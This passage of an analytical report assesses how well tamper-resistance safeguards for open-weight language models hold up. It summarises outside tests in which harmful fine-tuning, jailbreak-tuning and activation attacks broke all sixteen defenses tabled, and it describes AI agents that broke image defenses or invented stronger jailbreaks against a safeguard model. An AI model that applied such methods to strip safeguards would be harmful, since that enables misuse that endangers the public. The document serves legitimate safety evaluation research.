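Withholding a secret isn't always enough, though. The fingerprint schemes kept their questions secret and still failed because the thief could recognize the kind of question or answer involved. Comparing two models' weights worked without a planted secret, and it survived every attempt to retrain part of the model.

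A watermark's secrets let the owner recognize a stolen model, but they don't stop the thief from using it, which is a safeguard's job. The owner can keep them secret because the model runs without them.

An open-weight model has to run on the user's own computer, so the download has to include everything needed to run it. A developer who encrypts the weights also has to give the user the key. If the developer keeps one layer on a server, users can't run the model by themselves, so it is no longer open-weight.

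A developer can still filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This withholds the knowledge much as a password check withholds the password, except that an attacker may find the missing facts in a library. A developer who relies on refusals can't withhold anything comparable, because the model uses the same abilities to answer harmless requests.

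## How much should the older record count against direct evidence?

When the first tamper-resistant safeguards appeared, anyone guessing how long they would last had to use a failure rate from another field. Outside researchers have since attacked at least sixteen of these safeguards directly. How much that rate still matters depends on how many direct tests there are, how closely their results agree, and what counts as a failure in them.

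### TamperBench

The largest set of direct tests is TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, in nine ways. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two on harmless data and six on harmful data. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

For each model and attack pair, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result that met their utility floor, which allowed a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro.

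All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most damaging attack, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. For 14 of the 21, that attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and plain LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81, so an attacker who knew only the standard method would have done almost as well. In smaller tests on two larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples.

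Only five of the 21 models in this result had added protection against tampering, so the evidence about defenses comes from those five. They are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of ReFAT, Circuit Breakers, CRL, TAR and LAT. One of the 16 unprotected models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before any attack. TAR did best of the five defenses, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before the attack, compared with 45% for the original. Eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

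Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models, producing another 21 defended models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and attacks still produced an average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

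Some of these defenses were meant for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with either defense, however they tuned it. Booster may therefore help when a customer's data happens to contain a little harmful text, but that is a much easier problem than stopping someone who wants a harmful model.

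### Sixteen defenses

The table below combines results from TamperBench and the other outside tests. It covers methods that train a model to keep its safeguards when someone alters its weights or internal activations, but not ordinary unlearning methods such as RMU, whose main aim is to remove knowledge. A defense counts as broken if outsiders restored much of the harmful behavior or knowledge by tampering with at least one model that used it. Most of the aims listed follow descriptions by Hossain and colleagues or by Zloczower and colleagues, who ran the 72 longer attacks.

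| Defense | Aim or claim | Outside test | Result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | First claimed to resist 5,000 steps | Qi and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | WMDP-Bio above 60%; worst-case harmfulness about 0.76 | Reached only 36% in Che and colleagues' tests; low general ability |
| RepNoise | Resist 10,000 harmful examples | Qi and colleagues | Almost as harmful as the undefended model | Only at two of three learning rates |
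| SEAM | Lose general ability under harmful fine-tuning | Kuo and colleagues | Harmful answers to 73–96% of requests | The attack used no fine-tuning |
| Booster | Make harmful training steps less effective | Hossain and colleagues | Within 0.04 of undefended models | Resisted a weakened attack on Qwen3-8B |
| SDD | Lose general ability under harmful fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues | Within 0.04 of undefended models | None found |
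| RSN-Tune | Keep refusing after fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues | Within 0.04 of undefended models | None found |
| CRL | Disrupt harmful internal representations | Hossain and colleagues | Same average as the undefended model | Helped against harmless fine-tuning |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupt harmful internal representations | Hossain and colleagues | Worst case above 0.74 | None found |
| LAT | Withstand changes to internal activations | Hossain and colleagues | Worst case above 0.74 | One of its developers co-wrote the test |
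| ReFAT | Withstand removal of refusal | Hossain and colleagues | Worst case above 0.74 | None found |
| CTRL | Keep refusing after fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues | Average of at least 0.70 | Llama models lost most of their ability before the attack |
| T-Vaccine | Keep refusing when activations in some layers change | Hossain and colleagues | Average of at least 0.70 | Llama models lost most of their ability before the attack |
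| Vaccine | Keep refusing when activations change | Zloczower and colleagues | Nearly matched undefended Llama-3.1 | Harmfulness stayed lower on Llama-2 |
| VAA | Keep refusing when weights change slightly | Zloczower and colleagues | Nearly matched undefended Llama-3.1 | Held on Zephyr, with lower general ability |
| CTRAP | Produce only errors after harmful fine-tuning | Zloczower and colleagues | Nearly matched undefended Llama-3.1 | Lost some ability on Zephyr |
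| SAM-unlearning | Keep knowledge suppressed when weights change slightly | Rosati and colleagues | 60% on WMDP-Bio in 43–73 steps | Held for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate |

By this standard, all sixteen are broken. The table omits training-data filtering because researchers still disagree about how much resistance it adds.

SAM-unlearning shows how little a defense can contribute even when it slows an attack. It takes an unlearning method called NPO and adds protection against small weight changes. At the four higher learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried, attacks on plain NPO took 40 to 66 steps on average, and the protection added between zero and 17 steps.

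As with TAR and RepNoise, the learning rate mattered for the other methods. Of the ten earlier methods that Rosati and colleagues attacked, seven kept the model below 60% on WMDP-Bio for all 510 steps at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, all ten models passed 60% within an average of 126 steps or fewer.

Newer defenses therefore need outside tests at several settings. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports WMDP attacks of 150 updates at one fairly low learning rate, so it doesn't show what a higher rate would do. *RepSelect* (2026) includes an adaptive attack that estimates the defense's internal directions, but this attack was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case, which suggests it was a poor test.

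### Thousands of steps or several hundred

A count of breaks doesn't measure how much effort they took. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues write that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result they know of from outside testing is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ordinary unlearning and safety training can be undone within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer usually remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

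The claims are measured in examples and the outside results in steps, so the apparent drop of a factor of ten or more is uncertain. An attack on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps with eight examples per step, but only about 156 with 64. A defense that resisted 10,000 examples and one that resisted several hundred steps could therefore be equally good. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they repeat the finding, which makes the gap seem more certain than it is.

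TAR does not have this problem, because its developers first claimed thousands of steps and later reduced the claim to hundreds. For the field as a whole, the review supports only the conclusion that outside tests find less resistance than developers report, and the size of the difference is unclear.

Requiring thousands of steps might not deter attackers, since Casper and colleagues note that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that nobody yet knows whether post-training methods can create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

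### False claims and undiscovered flaws

A defense gets publicly broken only if its claim is false and someone finds the flaw and reports it. If f is the chance that the claim is false, and d is the chance that someone exposes a false claim, then

$$P(\text{publicly broken})=f\times d.$$

A field can have worse defenses and still see fewer breaks. Suppose that in one field 95% of defenses make false claims and researchers expose 95% of those, so about 90% of all its defenses are broken. In another field, 98% make false claims but researchers expose only 60% of those, so about 59% are broken. The second field looks better if we count breaks, but about 95% of its unbroken defenses make false claims, compared with about half in the first.

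The differences between attacks on inputs and attacks on weights affect these two chances separately.

| Difference | Chance that the claim is false | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has more options | Higher | Higher if many attacks work, lower if only rare ones do |
| The attacker can use more compute | Higher, unless the claim sets a limit | Higher for testers who can afford it |
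| No natural boundary separates tampering from retraining | Higher for broad claims | Lower, because developers can dispute whether an attack was fair |
| Developers claim only to raise the attacker's costs | Lower | Lower, because testers have to measure cost |
| Tests are expensive | Higher, because developers test less | Lower |

The attacker's extra options make a broad claim harder to satisfy, but each one that testers try also gives them another chance to expose a false claim.

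If developers make more modest claims, a falling failure rate is poor evidence of better protection. "This safeguard adds 50 steps to a standard attack" can be true of a method that anyone can defeat in an afternoon. If developers keep moving from claims of durable protection to claims about how much effort an attack takes, fewer of their claims will be false, even if the safeguards don't improve.

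Expensive tests are a particular concern because they make developers more likely to publish a false claim and other testers less likely to expose it. A tester can cheaply run many versions of an image attack on a small classifier, but not of a fine-tuning attack. If each TamperBench trial cost $10, its main search would cost about $75,000, although an attacker with a good recipe would need only one run. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive.

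The sizes of these effects are unknown, and some of them work in opposite directions. They support more pessimism about broad claims of durable protection, but not about every claim in the field. They are also a reason to discount a defense that has survived only because few people have attacked it.

### AI agents that break defenses

More readily available expertise could make flaws easier to find. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could break published image defenses without human help. An agent received a defense's paper and code and had to produce images that fooled the defense. The benchmark contained 51 implementations of real defenses and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course.

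In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent on real defenses broke 21% of them. Giving the agents an existing paper that explained how to break a defense did not help much. In the published version, an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, compared with 13% for one using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several agents combined broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Much of the difficulty came from messy research code. Models have improved a great deal since, so current agents could probably break well over 37% of the real defenses.

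In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, the harder job of inventing new attack methods. It started with a collection of existing attacks on language models and a script that scored new ones. The agent proposed an attack, tested it, and used the result to design the next. Its best attacks succeeded on up to 40% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against one safeguard model, while existing methods reached 10% or less. The agent did much worse without the existing attacks to build on.

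Both projects concern inputs, so they don't measure how well agents can tamper with weights. Fine-tuning attacks look at least as suitable for automation as input attacks, since TamperBench already searches for good attack settings without a person. If agents do make testing easier, more defenses will fail publicly, even if new defenses are no worse than old ones. But surviving those tests will also be stronger evidence that a defense works, because fewer false claims will go undetected.

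### A worked estimate

The four studies of defenses against adversarial inputs found failures in 42 of 44 cases. Their standards differed, so the total supports only a rough calculation. Carlini, Rando and colleagues credit the 2018 study with eight breaks instead of seven, and mention another study that broke nine defenses. Counting the eighth break and adding the other study would raise the estimate below by about three points.

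Start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n tests, the expected failure rate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if there had been two extra tests with one failure and one survival. To include the older record at a reduced weight, multiply its counts by a number c between 0 and 1:

$$\text{expected failure rate}=\frac{1+42c+k}{2+44c+n}.$$

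This is the first section's formula for combining a prior with direct tests. The prior counts as 2 + 44c tests, which is 46 at full weight (c = 1) and 6.4 at one-tenth weight (c = 0.1). If eight direct tests then produce eight failures, the estimate at one-tenth weight is (1 + 4.2 + 8)/(2 + 4.4 + 8), or about 92%. The last column uses all sixteen defenses from the table.

| Weight of the older record | No direct tests | 8 failures in 8 tests | 16 failures in 16 tests |
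|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| One-tenth | 81.3% | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| None | 50.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Before any direct tests, the estimate varies by more than 43 points depending on how much weight the older record is given. After eight failures it varies by about four points, and after sixteen by less than one. People should now expect nearly the same thing from the next defense of this kind, whether they consider image defenses irrelevant or a perfect comparison.

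The older record also can't justify much extra pessimism. Suppose a skeptic argues that tampering is so much harder to stop that the prior probability of failure should be 99%, and gives that prior the weight of 46 tests. After sixteen failures, the estimate is 99.3% instead of 95.2%. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a single new safeguard. It matters more to someone funding a hundred attempts in the hope that a few will last, who would expect about five to last at 95.2% and fewer than one at 99.3%.

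The weight given to the older record would matter again if the results changed. Suppose the next eight defenses all survived outside tests, so that 16 of 24 had failed. The estimated chance of failure would be 84% with the older record at full weight, 70% at one-tenth weight and 65% without it. Giving the older record full weight would make a forecaster slow to notice that the new methods worked.

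### Which defenses get tested

The calculation treats the tested defenses as a fair sample of all defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues' search for image defenses shows that outsiders may test only a small part of a field. They found 1,652 papers that might describe a defense. After they checked by hand for working links to code and removed near-duplicates, 211 were left. They could get the code running for only 46, and most of the others didn't work after a few hours of trying. The 44 defenses in the older record are a similarly small part of the field.

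Selection can bias the failure rate in either direction. Testers may choose defenses that look easy to break, or famous ones that have already survived some scrutiny. Publication is a clearer source of bias, because a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Suppose the true failure rate is 70%, and researchers publish every successful attack but only a tenth of the failed ones. The published failure rate would be

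$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.1\times0.30}\approx 96\%.$$

The true rate could therefore be much better than a published rate of around 95%. The main studies on both sides partly guard against this because they chose a set of defenses and reported the result for each, and several also reported partial successes. But Hossain and colleagues did not choose their five released models and seven methods to rebuild at random, and the estimate applies only to defenses that someone tests.

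### Related defenses

The formula also assumes that each test provides separate information. But many of the sixteen defenses share a design, so when one fails, others like it are more likely to fail too. Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning all train a model to withstand small changes, and CRL is an extension of Circuit Breakers. Ten of the defenses also share a test, TamperBench, and most of its experiments used Llama models.

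A rough correction is to count the sixteen failures as four, which is about the number of distinct designs. The estimate is then 94% with the older record at full weight, 88% at one-tenth weight and 83% without it. The older record also repeats designs, which is one argument for giving it less than full weight. Circuit Breakers appears in both records because Nasr and colleagues broke it with prompts and Hossain and colleagues broke it by tampering, but counting it once barely changes the result.

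Failures of related defenses are also weaker evidence against a new design that works differently. If a new defense works the same way as Vaccine, nearly all the pessimism from those failures should apply to it.

### What counts as a break

The estimate depends more on what counts as a break than on how much weight the older record gets. The table counts a defense as broken if it failed on at least one model. A more generous reader could treat four of the sixteen as unbroken: SEAM, because the attack didn't test its claim about fine-tuning; VAA, because it didn't fail on Zephyr; and CTRL and T-Vaccine, because some of the attacked models were already nearly useless. With 12 failures in 16 tests, the estimate falls to 89% with the older record at full weight, 77% at one-tenth weight and 72% without it.

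That reading is probably too generous, since a defense that ruins the model before release has failed in another way. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in unlearning. In its relearning attacks on 11 unlearned models, the models made with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some of the others recovered little because unlearning had already wrecked their general behavior. A tester who measured only accuracy on the forgotten subjects would have ranked the wrecked models as the most resistant.

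A score that combines safety and ability avoids that mistake. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) multiplied the share of hazardous biology questions a model got wrong by its average score on three general tests, and tracked the result over 500 steps of fine-tuning. TAR had a safety score of 0.917 but an ability score of only 0.144, which put it last among eleven models. LAT scored 0.321 and an undefended model scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with only 100 questions per test. The undefended model was also a slightly newer version of Llama than the one used for LAT.
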